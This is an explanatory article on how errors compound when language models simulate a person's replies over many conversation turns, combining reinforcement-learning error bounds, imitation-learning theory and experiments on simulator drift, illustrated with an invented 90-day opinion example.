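# Compounding error when simulating a person's responses over many turns of conversation

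## What does it mean to simulate a person turn by turn?

A user simulator is a program that produces the replies a human user would give in a conversation with a machine. Today it is usually a large language model that takes in a description of a person and the conversation so far, then writes that person's next message. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang et al., 2026) defines the task as drawing one utterance from a probability distribution, P(next utterance | conversation so far, personal context). The personal context can be almost empty, in which case the simulator stands in for an average user. It can also be a handful of traits, such as age, job and writing style, or everything on record about one individual, including chat logs, documents and past interactions. Forecasting what a particular person will come to think requires that individual record.

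User simulation became a research area in the mid-1990s because real conversations with spoken dialogue systems were slow and expensive to collect, according to *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations* (Pietquin and Hastie, 2012). Early simulators followed rules. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007), Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues gave a simulated caller a goal (a central bar that serves beer, and its phone number) and a stack of things still to say. The program took the next thing to say from the top of the stack. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes how researchers later began prompting assistant language models to play the user, and presents models trained for that role.

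To simulate a conversation, the simulator needs a partner to take turns with. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop with two steps. The assistant samples an answer given the history, then the simulator samples the next user message given the task, the history and that answer. Both messages join the history, and the loop repeats. From here on, a turn means one reply by the person together with the AI's answer to it.

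The important step is adding the simulator's message to the conversation history. The simulator then treats that message the same way as those the real person wrote. If it writes on turn 12 that the person cycles to work, the simulated person is a cyclist for the rest of the conversation, whether or not the real person cycles.

### The person as an environment

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and observing what follows, has long used programs of this kind. An agent takes an action, its environment moves to a new state, and the agent acts again. A world model learns to predict the environment's next state from the current state and the agent's action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds carry working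 models of the world and try out actions on them, and to Richard Sutton's Dyna, a design from around 1990 that combined real experience, a learned model and planning in one loop.

Applied to conversation, the parallel makes the AI the agent, its answers the actions, and the person the environment, which can seem backwards. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) call the user the environment's transition function, meaning whatever turns the conversation and the AI's latest answer into the next state of the conversation. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models whose predictions are text, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) count a user's reply as a possible next state, alongside a webpage or terminal output.

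An AI's policy is the rule it uses to choose its answers. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a whole conversation as a product with two factors per turn: the probability of the person's message given everything before it, and the probability that the policy assigns to the AI's answer. The person's factor depends only on the conversation so far. So in principle one can replace the AI and keep the same simulated person, though a simulator that learned from conversations with the old AI may respond badly to the new one.

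A rollout is a simulated sequence in which each prediction becomes input to the next. Its horizon is its length in turns or steps. One-step error is the error in predicting the next reply or state when everything before it is real. Compounding error is the error that builds up over a rollout because later predictions are based on earlier mistaken ones.

The parallel is weaker when it comes to state. A world model of chess can be given the entire position, but a person's state includes memories, moods and reasons that never appear in the chat, and a simulator usually has only the transcript. Some designs add to the transcript. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has its simulated customer produce a short rationale and an intent score with every reply, which gives the program an explicit record of the customer's reasoning and intent. But the scores it learned from were also inferred from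 dialogue.

### Why anyone runs such simulations

Researchers simulate people turn by turn mostly to build and test assistants. A log of real conversations holds only the replies people gave to one particular assistant. A different assistant will, within a turn or two, produce a message that nobody in the log answered. In *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) argued that, for learned dialogue systems, a fixed collection of conversations is far too small to explore the possible strategies and may not contain the best one, whereas a simulated user can respond to strategies nobody has tried. Cost and safety are also reasons to simulate. Suh and colleagues note that simulated conversations are cheap and easy to multiply, and that they spare people from dealing with a half-trained model.

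The other, more ambitious use is to study effects of talking to an AI that may show only after weeks or months, such as dependence on it or a slow change of opinion. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, list the obstacles to studying these effects in people: participants drop out, they behave differently when they know they are being logged, and it would be unethical to expose them to some of the AI behaviour that most needs study. A simulation can run through three months of conversation in hours. In principle, it can also simulate the same three months without the AI, whereas a real person lives through only one version. Mitchell and colleagues observe that most current simulators span only a few sessions.

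### One person, 1,800 turns

As an example, one person rates the statement "My city should charge drivers to enter the centre" before her first conversation with the AI. She gives it 40 on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). For the next 90 days she talks with the AI for 20 turns a day, or 1,800 turns in all, about whatever she likes, including recipes, a quarrel at work and occasionally traffic. On day 90 she rates the statement again, this time at 48.

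A simulator starts from a description of her and her initial rating of 40. It runs all 1,800 turns with the same AI, and its version of her ends at 62, so the error on day 90 is 14 points. These figures are invented for the calculations. The state to track is her rating after each turn. This is the number she would give if asked, though nobody will ask her 1,800 times, and asking that often would probably change her answer.

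To estimate how the AI changed her opinion, one also has to simulate the same 90 days without it. If that run ends at 45, the simulated effect of the AI is 62 minus 45, or 17 points. Any error that both runs share cancels in the subtraction, and the rest remains in the result. The run without the AI is hard to produce because it has no turns. A program that can only write chat replies can't simulate it, so something else has to model her ordinary life.

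### The reply, the conversation and the conclusion

A simulator can be accurate about three things. The first is the next reply, or whether it writes what she would write given the real conversation so far. The second is the course of the whole conversation, including when she objects, changes the subject and gives up. The third is the conclusion, which in the example is a single number on day 90.

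Researchers have drawn similar distinctions for some time. Pietquin and Hastie divided measures of simulator quality into turn-level and dialogue-level measures, and criticized the turn-level ones for not measuring whether a sequence of replies is coherent. Li and colleagues separate single-step accuracy from consistency over many steps, and both from usefulness to an agent. Chen and colleagues reward their simulated customer separately for ending at the right level of intent and for following a similar path to it, since customers can reach the same final intent by quite different paths.

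How much accuracy each target needs depends on the job. A plausible next reply is enough to check whether an assistant handles a vague request sensibly. Training an assistant over full conversations requires more, because an assistant trained with simulated users who never lose patience will learn to expect unlimited patience. For predicting the conclusion, wording hardly matters, and an error of five points out of 100 might be acceptable.

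The three have no fixed order of difficulty. If her view of road charges barely moves in three months, guessing 40 for day 90 will be fairly accurate, and that guess takes no ability to write her replies. If her view moves a lot because of a few particular exchanges, the conclusion may be the hardest of the three to get right.

Even a perfect simulator would not reproduce her actual transcript, because she would not type the same words if she lived the same Tuesday twice. A fair test is therefore whether her real conversation looks like a typical draw from the simulated ones. Chen and colleagues allow for this variation by comparing simulated and real sessions within groups of similar customers. Her rating of 48 on day 90 is likewise one of a range of ratings she might have given.

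### Bias, noise and missing facts

Bias is error in the same direction each time. Suppose the simulated woman gives in a little too easily whenever the AI makes an argument. If the AI's arguments mostly favour the charge, every such exchange pushes her rating slightly too high.

Noise varies at random around zero. The simulator may make her slightly too warm towards the charge on one turn and slightly too cool on the next. Because a language model draws its replies at random, two rollouts from the same starting point will end in different places. Running the 90 days a hundred times and averaging the endings removes most of the noise from the simulator's own draws, but it doesn't reduce the bias or the element of chance in her real life.

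The simulator also lacks some facts about the person. Her brother might run a delivery firm in the city centre, for instance, and she has never mentioned him to the AI. Phan and colleagues point out that chat logs record what users say but generally omit why they say it and how they took the assistant's answer. The 2006 survey had already listed a user's goal, memory and preferences as things that shape replies and can't be observed directly. Over months, events outside the chat and changes in the user's goals also matter, as Mitchell and colleagues note. For example, a description written on day 0 could not include the city doubling its bus fares on day 31.

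For this one woman, the unmentioned brother works much like a bias, because he shifts her real answers away from the simulated ones in the same direction month after month. Across a thousand people, unmentioned facts can shift answers in different directions. Some people have brothers with delivery vans and others have asthma, so the average forecast may be close to the truth even though most of the individual forecasts are wrong. Better training can reduce a bias, but it can't supply facts about a person that are missing from the simulator's input.

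### Why a good next reply is weak evidence about day 90

The standard way to measure one-step error is to replay real conversations. In the procedure Suh and colleagues describe, the simulator proposes a message for each human turn, given the real conversation up to that point. The researchers compare the proposal with what the human actually wrote, then discard it and keep the human's real message in the history for the next turn.

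So in a replay, a mistake can't affect later turns. A simulator scored this way on the 90-day record predicts turn 900 from 899 turns of her real words, which contain no trace of any mistake it made at turn 300. In a rollout, it predicts turn 900 from 899 turns that it helped to write, including any mistakes it made.

The errors that matter can also be too small for the test to detect. An error of one hundredth of a point per turn towards the road charge would not show up in any comparison of two chat messages. If none of it faded, it would add up to 18 points by day 90, more than the whole error in the example. If her opinion tends to return to its earlier level between conversations, most of those 18 points might never appear. We can't tell from a next-reply score which of these happens.

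An average over replies also gives too much weight to the wrong things. Most of the 1,800 replies concern recipes and work, so the simulator's score depends mainly on those. Her reply to the one good argument about buses, perhaps on day 52, may decide where she ends up, but it makes up only 1/1,800 of the score.

The conversations in such tests are also short. Suh and colleagues cap their simulated conversations at five turns, which is enough for 91% of those in WildChat, a large public collection of real chats with AI. The customer-service sessions that Chen and colleagues use run from 3 to 15 turns. The 90-day record is hundreds of times longer than the five-turn cap and is interrupted by 89 nights. Mitchell and colleagues give an example of a difference that can be hard to see in a transcript: ten signs of distress in one sitting may be curiosity, while the same ten spread over ten weekly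 sessions may be a pattern of rising risk, and both take up about the same amount of text.

A simulator can also score badly on individual replies and still end close to the right result. One that spells too well and writes messages twice as long as hers would lose marks on nearly every reply, but it might still finish within five points of 48.

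## How fast can small errors grow?

Researchers in reinforcement learning have proved limits on how large the error in a rollout can get after many steps, given the error on one step. Those limits range from small to implausibly large, depending mostly on whether an existing error is assumed to fade, stay the same or grow from one step to the next.

### The chance that the simulation has gone astray

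The simplest result concerns probabilities. Suppose the simulated woman and the real one are in exactly the same state before a turn, and the simulator gets the probabilities of what follows slightly wrong. Total variation distance measures this error as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they share no possible outcomes. If she has a 30% chance of rating the road charge above 50 after the turn and the simulator makes it 31%, the distance is at least 0.01. Let ε be the largest distance the simulator can produce on any one turn, from any state.

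After turn 1, the distance between the simulated and real distributions is at most ε. Putting both through the same process can't make them easier to tell apart, so without a new error the distance would still be at most ε after turn 2. The simulator's error on turn 2 adds at most another ε. The distance is therefore at most 2ε after turn 2 and, by the same argument, at most Tε after turn T.

This limit quickly stops being useful. Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so once T reaches 1/ε, the limit allows any outcome. With ε at 0.01, that happens after 100 turns, at the end of day 5. Keeping the limit below 0.1 through day 90 would require an ε below about 1 in 18,000.

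Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that adding a full ε on every turn somewhat overstates the error, because it counts some of the same probability more than once. They instead track the overlap, which is the share of probability that the two distributions still have in common. Each turn preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap, so the distance after T turns is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With ε at 0.01, this bound is 0.63 after 100 turns, whereas adding ε each turn already gives 1. By turn 1,800, this bound is also almost exactly 1.

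They also prove that no better limit exists without further assumptions, using a world with only two states. In the real version, each state leads only to itself. In the model, the first state changes to the second with probability ε at every step and never changes back. In the road charge example, the real woman would never change her mind, while the simulated one would have a 1% chance per turn of changing hers permanently. After 100 turns, 63% of the simulated women would have changed their minds. The example depends on the change being permanent.

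### Totals over a whole conversation

Sometimes we want a total over all the turns, such as the expected number of turns, out of 1,800, on which her rating is above 50. The error in the probability of a rating above 50 is at most ε on turn 1, 2ε on turn 2 and so on, so the error in the expected total over T turns is at most εT(T + 1)/2, or roughly half of εT². If ε is 0.0001, the distribution of her final state is off by at most 0.18, but the expected count could be off by as much as 162 turns. Doubling the period from 90 days to 180 would quadruple that to 648 turns.

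The original result of this kind is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Their algorithm builds a model of an unknown environment as it explores, and they needed to know how accurate the model had to be before the algorithm could plan with it. The lemma shows that a policy earns nearly the same reward over T steps in the model as in reality if every transition probability in the model is close enough to the true one. The permitted error shrinks with the square of T and with the square of the number of states. This was good news for them, because learning would have been infeasible if the permitted error had shrunk exponentially.

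*A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the lemma in its current form, in which the error in total reward grows with the square of the effective horizon (roughly, how many steps ahead still count). A second version adds a term for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the one under test. This term matters when the simulated person talks to a different AI from the one in the data.

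Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded behaviour, separately found the same quadratic growth. A simulator trained on chat logs learns this way, with the person as the expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*) pointed out that such a program's own actions determine which situations it meets next, whereas ordinary supervised learning assumes that test cases come from the same source as training cases. They proved an upper limit on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the horizon.

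*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation of how errors compound. Suppose a simulator makes its first mistake with probability ε on each turn of a T-turn conversation, and gets every later turn wrong too. The first mistake falls on turn t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1) and leads to T − t + 1 wrong turns. Averaging over t gives at most about εT² wrong turns, or T if that is smaller. With ε at 0.001 and 1,800 turns, the exact average is 966 wrong turns. A simulator with the same error rate that recovered immediately from every mistake would get 1.8 turns wrong on average.

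So nearly all the loss comes from the assumption that the simulator never recovers. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) discusses a measure called recoverability, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When that amount is small, some training methods achieve losses that grow only in proportion to the horizon. But those methods require asking the expert what to do in situations that the program's own actions led to. For a user simulator, that would mean showing the real woman a conversation she never had and asking what she would say next.

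*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) qualifies a result by Ross and Bagnell. They had shown that if only the error rate per step is known, no one can guarantee that the total error from plain copying will grow more slowly than the square of the number of steps. But the error rate per step leaves out much of the information in the data. In the example that proves their result, a learner that had watched one complete demonstration could have made no mistakes.

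### Errors in points

Total variation distance is a poor measure for ratings because it ignores how far apart they are. If the real woman is certain to answer 48.0 and the simulated one 48.1, the two distributions don't overlap, so the distance is 1. It would also be 1 if the simulated woman were certain to answer 95. Asadi, Misra and Littman make this objection in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and instead use Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 points when the simulated answer is 48.1 and 47 points when it is 95.

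Their result depends on a carry-over factor, L, which they call a Lipschitz constant. If two copies of the woman start with ratings one point apart, and their ratings are 0.99 points apart after the same turn, L is 0.99. Strictly, L is the largest such ratio anywhere on the scale.

To see how errors build up, imagine starting the simulator from the real woman's state just before some turn and running it for that turn only. The result is at most ε away from the real outcome, where ε is now the one-step error in points. It is also at most L times the existing gap away from where the long simulation ends up, because the same program produced both from starting points that far apart. So the new gap is at most L times the old gap, plus ε. With no gap at the start, the limit after K turns is

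ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(K − 1)).

If L is 1, the sum is Kε. If L is below 1, the sum never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the conversation lasts. If L is above 1, the sum grows exponentially.

Asadi and colleagues show that L can be the smaller of two factors, the simulator's and the real person's, so in principle differences need to fade in only one of them. But ε has to hold in every state the rollout could reach. If simulated opinions keep drifting while real ones settle back, the simulator and the woman will disagree more about the next turn as the simulation strays further, and ε has to cover the largest of those disagreements.

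The theorem also assumes a fixed sequence of actions. In a conversation, this would mean that the AI gives the same 1,800 answers whatever the person writes. A real AI responds to what she writes, and if it tends to agree with people, it may speak more favorably about the charge to a simulated woman who has come to like it more. The relevant L therefore describes the woman and the AI together.

L can also vary along the scale. Suppose she would join a campaign for the charge and start spending her evenings with its supporters if her rating reached 50. The gap between 49.5 and 50.5 could then grow to 20 points within a month, even if differences elsewhere on the scale tend to fade. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists hidden state, branching futures and abrupt changes among the reasons long rollouts are fragile in robotics, and all three also occur in a person's life.

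### The 90 days in numbers

Suppose L is constant and the simulator has a bias of 0.05 points a turn towards the road charge. For deterministic linear systems, the formula can give the actual error, not just a limit. The last column of the table replaces the bias with noise of 0.5 points a turn, independent between turns, and gives the typical size of the error (its standard deviation).

| Carry-over factor L | Bias: error after day 1 (20 turns) | After day 15 (300 turns) | After day 90 (1,800 turns) | Noise: typical error after day 90 |
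|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.999 | 1.0 | 13 | 42 | 11 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 15 | 90 | 21 |
| 1.01 | 1.1 | 94 | off the scale | off the scale |

At L = 1, earlier errors don't fade, and the bias adds up to 90 points. At L = 0.99, the error levels off at 5 points. At L = 1.01, it passes 100 points after about 306 turns, on day 16. The formula doesn't limit the rating, but her rating starts at 40 and can't go above 100, so an error of 90 only means that the simulated woman reached complete agreement long before.

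Halving the bias would halve every error in those columns, while lowering L from 1 to 0.99 reduces the day-90 error from 90 points to 5. Yet after one day the errors for L = 0.99, 1 and 1.01 are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points, too close to tell apart by asking a person for a rating. We may therefore be able to estimate the bias roughly from a short test, but we can learn almost nothing about L from it.

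If L is 0.99, about 18% of any gap disappears over a day's 20 turns. If L is 0.999, about 2% does. Either value could describe someone with fairly settled opinions, but the errors on day 90 would be 5 points and 42 points respectively. The gap could also shrink only overnight, and if it shrank by a tenth each night, the error from the same bias would level off at 10 points.

Noise builds up more slowly than bias because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The squares of the typical errors add, so at L = 1 the typical error after K turns is 0.5 times the square root of K, or about 21 points after 1,800 turns. At L = 0.99 it levels off at 0.5/√(1 − L²), or about 3.5 points. The noise on each turn is ten times the size of the bias, but at L = 1 the accumulated bias catches up with the typical accumulated noise by turn 100. Averaging a hundred rollouts would cut the error from noise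 from 21 points to about 2, but would not reduce the 90-point error from bias.

The error grows this slowly only if the noise is independent from turn to turn. If the simulator gives her a random mood each morning that pushes all of that day's 20 turns the same way by half a point, the typical error after 90 days at L = 1 is about 95 points, slightly more than the error from the bias.

### Matching the transcript or the conclusion

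Small errors can compound so quickly that long simulations seem impossible. If a simulator matches the real person's message 99% of the time, and each turn is independent, the chance of matching all 1,800 messages is 0.99¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 70 million.

The arithmetic is correct, but even a perfect simulator would fail that test. A huge number of different conversations lead to the same final rating. Suppose only 20 of the 1,800 turns affect her view of road charges. A simulator that gets each of those right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of getting all 20 right, and missing one might move her final rating by a point or not at all.

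Two distributions of conclusions can never differ more than the distributions of transcripts that lead to them, and they can differ far less. For example, if a simulator spells better than the person it simulates, its distribution of transcripts could have a total variation distance close to 1 from hers, while its distribution of final ratings matches hers exactly.

### What happens in experiments

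In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) tested how errors grow in a system whose stability they could set. The system's state was three numbers. At each step, a fixed rule combined them, then added a random push and a little noise. The stability setting, which engineers call a pole, has the same effect as L over the long run. When the pole is below 1, a gap between two runs eventually shrinks, though with three linked numbers the gap may widen for a few steps first.

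Researchers trained neural networks to predict a system's next step, then fed the predictions back in as inputs. In stable systems, which have poles below 1, the error soon levelled off. The predictions got much worse as the pole approached 1, and above 1 the error grew so fast that computing and plotting it became impractical. When the pole was below 0.25, its exact value made little difference. The researchers also varied the noise, number of dimensions, training data and network design, and concluded that the system's own dynamics had the strongest effect on the size and shape of the error.

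If this carries over to people, it would be worth finding out early whether a person's opinions return to where they were after a small push, regardless of which model simulates her. But the choice of model also matters. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of world model on the same simulated physics, games and robot tasks, and let each run on its own predictions. One, MoSim, computes each state only from the state immediately before it. Its error started low and then grew exponentially with the length of the rollout. The errors of the other three (a recurrent network, a transformer and a diffusion model) changed much less.

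They suggest this is likely because those three gradually lose the details of the starting point and fall back on general knowledge of how the world behaves. A simulated person's error could level off for the same reason, if the program loses the individual's details and gives a typical person's responses instead. An error that stays level can still be large. When the models predicted 90 steps from 10 real ones, MoSim's mean squared error for a spinning object was 0.63, compared with 2.3 for the diffusion model, 64 for the transformer and 342 for the recurrent network. On the Atari game Pong, where things change abruptly, MoSim did worst, with an error of 2,684 compared with the diffusion model's 333.

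On the spinning task, error fell as rollouts got longer, probably because the object stopped moving and became easy to predict. Someone who has made up her mind about road charges and stopped thinking about them may also be easy to predict.

### Upper bounds are not forecasts

The limits derived above are the largest errors that their assumptions allow. The actual error may be a tiny fraction of the limit, so a number calculated from one of these formulas is not a prediction.

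In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) studied models that predict the state of a network of connected parts. For each kind of network, they estimated a factor that plays the role of L. The estimates ran from 8.7 to 225. If an early error grew by even the lowest factor at every step, it would be about 10^30 times larger after 32 steps. But in the experiments, the median error after 32 steps was between 0.00017 and 0.0005 for every kind of network, and it had hardly changed since step 4. The network with the factor of 225 had the lowest error. The factor can overstate error growth because it multiplies together a worst case for each layer of the model, and those worst cases need not occur together. When Song and Cai disturbed models of networks with fixed connections, the disturbance quickly died away.

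Still, 5 of the 21 combinations of network and random seed diverged, including all three seeds for one kind of network. A high limit is a reason to check whether a rollout is stable.

Treating the limits as forecasts also leads some people to keep simulations short. According to Luo and colleagues, some researchers run their models for fewer than ten steps at a time, starting from real data, because of the quadratic limit. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained agents on simulated runs, or rollouts, that routinely lasted 64 to 512 steps, and roughly matched the leading methods over 33 datasets. To limit compounding error, they rescaled the values inside the network at each layer and stopped a rollout when several copies of the model disagreed too much about what came next. Versions with short rollouts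 failed because they relied more on an overestimate of the value of everything after the rollout ended. The quadratic limit alone would have given little reason to try such long rollouts, although these were mostly simulated control tasks, which are very different from conversation.

A number from one of these formulas can also be too low. In the simulation lemma, ε is the worst error over every possible state, which Luo and colleagues note is hard to achieve or even measure in practice. A replay test measures the average error over real conversations. If someone uses that average as ε, the result is no longer an upper limit, because the simulated woman may wander into conversations unlike any in the test, where the simulator's errors are much larger.

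### Why training on the next message can be enough

Foster and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, language models avoid the full quadratic growth in error, even though they learn to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reason is that they are trained with log loss, which penalises a model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person actually wrote. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of its parts, and logarithms turn products into sums. Minimising the total log loss, added up token by token, is therefore the same as making the recorded conversations, taken whole, as probable as possible.

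The guarantee requires that one of the models that training can choose from be exactly right, and that the total score stay within a fixed range however long the conversation runs. The error then depends on the number of recorded conversations and the number of those models, but not on the number of turns.

The final rating always lies between 0 and 100, so it meets the condition on scores. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate models, one of them exactly right, and 8,000 complete 90-day records to learn from. The guarantee then implies, with 95% confidence, that the average final rating in simulation would be within 5 points of the real average. The 5-point bound would be the same for five-turn conversations. Real language models have far more than 1,000 possible settings, so applying the theory to them requires a more elaborate way of counting those settings.

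Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, varying how long the expert performed. For the robot, the gap between the imitator and the expert didn't depend on the length of the performance, and for the game it shrank slightly as the length increased. In small experiments on generating text, performance also mostly didn't depend on length, though they describe those results as more nuanced.

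The guarantee is weaker for totals over all the turns. When the expert's behaviour is partly random, as a person's is, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the horizon, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. The theorem also assumes that the recordings are as long as the rollouts, so a simulator trained on five-turn chats has no such guarantee for turn 900, however many chats are in its training data.

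### When no available model is exactly right

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drop the assumption that one of the candidate models is exactly right. They measure error with squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. They show that training with log loss can pick a model whose error over whole sequences grows with their length, on the order of ε² times the length, even when the best available model has an error of at most ε².

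In an invented example, simulator A is exactly right about 999 people in 1,000. It predicts the remaining person badly, with an extra log loss of 1 per message compared with a perfect model, so its average extra loss over everyone is 0.001. Simulator B is slightly wrong about everybody, with an extra loss of 0.0009 per message. B has the lower average loss, so training favors it. But this extra loss is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it adds up over a conversation. After five messages, B's total is 0.0045, which is negligible. After 1,800, it is 1.62, which can be enough to make B's conversations easy to tell from real ones, while A would still be exactly right about 999 people in 1,000.

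Rohatgi and colleagues show that better training could in principle avoid this growth in error with length, because the data contain enough information to find a model nearly as good as the best one available. But the known method for finding it requires too much computation to be practical. They also prove that any training objective that adds up a loss for each token leads to the same growth in the worst case. For one simple family of models, they show that no efficient algorithm can do much better, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

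Simulating a person almost certainly falls under this second set of results. Rohatgi and colleagues mention two common reasons why no available model is exactly right. The model may have less information than the expert, or it may be too limited to copy the expert's behaviour. Both apply to the woman in the example. Her reply on day 60 may depend on a remark the AI made on day 3, and a simulator that keeps only a summary of the early weeks can't reproduce that dependence. Her habits of thought may also change in ways that no earlier record contains.

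Facts missing from the transcript, such as her brother's delivery firm, cause a slightly different problem. A good enough simulator could learn the correct distribution of next replies across all the people who could have produced the same transcript. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues would then apply to that group, but not to this particular woman.

The error growth that Rohatgi and colleagues prove is also a worst case. They show that errors grow with length for some combinations of behaviour and available models, but not how close a language model playing a real person comes to that worst case.

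## How do simulated users go wrong as a conversation goes on?

The bounds in the previous section treat a simulator's error on each turn as a single number, but language models that play users make several kinds of error. They lose track of what the user wants, contradict themselves, slip back into acting like a polite assistant, agree too readily and build on their own mistakes. "Drift" usually means a gradual departure from the person, goal or traits that the simulator should represent. Some of these faults get worse as the conversation goes on, while others are just as bad in the first message.

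### Losing the goal

Suppose a simulated traveller wants a hotel room on Monday, or else Tuesday, or else Wednesday. Monday is full, and the traveller asks for Friday instead of Tuesday. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in 500 travel-booking tasks. Each goal is about 900 words long and takes 11 to 38 steps in a fixed order, with fallbacks (try taxis once every train is full) and dependencies (book the taxi for half an hour before dinner). A script decides which bookings succeed, so almost any departure from the plan is the simulator's error.

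With plain instructions, the open-weight model Qwen3 235B failed 137 of the 500 tasks. A second language model, acting as judge, found 304 errors in those conversations. Half of them (152) were goal drift, meaning the simulator skipped a step, gave up on an option too early or took tasks out of order. Another 136 errors occurred when it ended the conversation before finishing. The researchers did not check the judge's labels against human labels.

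The study's remedy, ReUST, has the simulator write a short record before every message: the current task, what it has tried, how that turned out and what to do next. This reduced failures to 34 and cases of goal drift to 22. Repeating the whole goal in every prompt cut the success rate from 72.6% to 64.2%, so the problem wasn't just that the instructions were too far back in the text. Listing the options tried and remaining, without any reasoning about the latest result, cut the success rate to 35%. In about half of those runs, the simulated traveller booked a taxi and then kept asking for the other car models on the list. ReUST lowered the success rate of the smallest model in the study from 25% to 17%.

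The success rate also fell as tasks got longer, with or without ReUST. This could happen even if a simulator doesn't get worse as it goes. With a constant 98.7% chance of getting each step right, it would complete 87% of 11-step tasks and 61% of 38-step tasks. To find out whether the error rate itself rises, we need a score for each message.

### Contradicting an earlier statement

A simulated woman might say on turn 12 that she cycles to work, then complain on turn 400 about the price of parking at her office. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) defines three measures of consistency that cover this and related faults. All three use a language model as judge, which outputs a verdict J of 1 if two pieces of text are consistent and 0 if they are not.

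Prompt-to-line consistency compares each of the simulator's T messages, r₁ to r_T, with the description of the person, P:

(1/T) × Σ J(P, r_t), summed over t = 1 to T

The result is the share of messages that fit the description. Line-to-line consistency compares each message with all the earlier ones:

(1/(T − 1)) × Σ min J(r_i, r_t), summed over t = 2 to T, with the minimum over all i < t

Because of the minimum, a message scores 0 if it contradicts even one earlier message. Q&A consistency uses K questions about the person, such as whether crowds make him anxious. For each question, the judge compares the answer that follows from the description, a_k, with the answer that follows from the conversation up to turn t, â_t,k:

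(1/(TK)) × Σ Σ J(a_k, â_t,k), summed over t = 1 to T and k = 1 to K

This can detect a change of belief that isn't obvious from any single message. The judge agreed with human raters slightly more often than the raters agreed with one another, but on Q&A consistency in casual chat it agreed with them only half the time.

Abdulhai and colleagues applied the measures to three roles: a patient with one of 100 invented conditions talking to a therapist, a student with one of 27 learning styles talking to a teacher, and a chat partner with a life story. Three small open-weight models played each role in about 800 conversations per role.

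Contradictions between messages were less common than departures from the description. Line-to-line scores were 0.9 or higher in seven of the nine combinations of model and role, while prompt-to-line scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.96. For two of the models, line-to-line consistency rose as conversations got longer, while prompt-to-line consistency fell. This is surprising because a later message has more earlier messages to contradict. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that messages that depart from the description tend to agree with one another. For example, if a simulated woman became a keen motorist on turn 30 and stayed one, her line-to-line score would be nearly perfect.

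### Slipping back into the assistant's manner

Developers train most language models to be helpful and harmless, which often makes them cheerful too, so they are poorly prepared to play someone who is depressed, bored or rude. Abdulhai and colleagues report that simulated patients tend to be "cured" within a few turns. For example, after three sympathetic messages, a patient who couldn't get out of bed might thank the therapist and plan a hike.

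The prompt-to-line scores for one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, show how this depends on length.

| Role | 10 utterances | 20 utterances | 40 utterances | 60 utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Student | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Chat partner | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Each score is an average over all the simulator's messages in a conversation, so with a constant error rate it would stay the same as conversations got longer. The patient's falling score therefore suggests that its later messages were worse. If the longer conversations started out like the shorter ones, the last 20 utterances of a 60-utterance conversation would average only about 0.44. But the student's score barely changed, and the chat partner did worst near the start, so not all simulators drift this way.

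Larger models didn't solve the problem with simulated patients. In a smaller sample, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.64 in that role and Qwen3 32B scored 0.46. All of these models are well behind the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

Another way to look for fading is to check whether the simulated person is still recognisable. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) trained a classifier to tell speakers apart using real transcripts of appeals court hearings, school board meetings and district council committees. They then had language models play everyone in a simulated meeting, and compared how often the classifier picked the intended speaker in the first and last 10% of the simulation.

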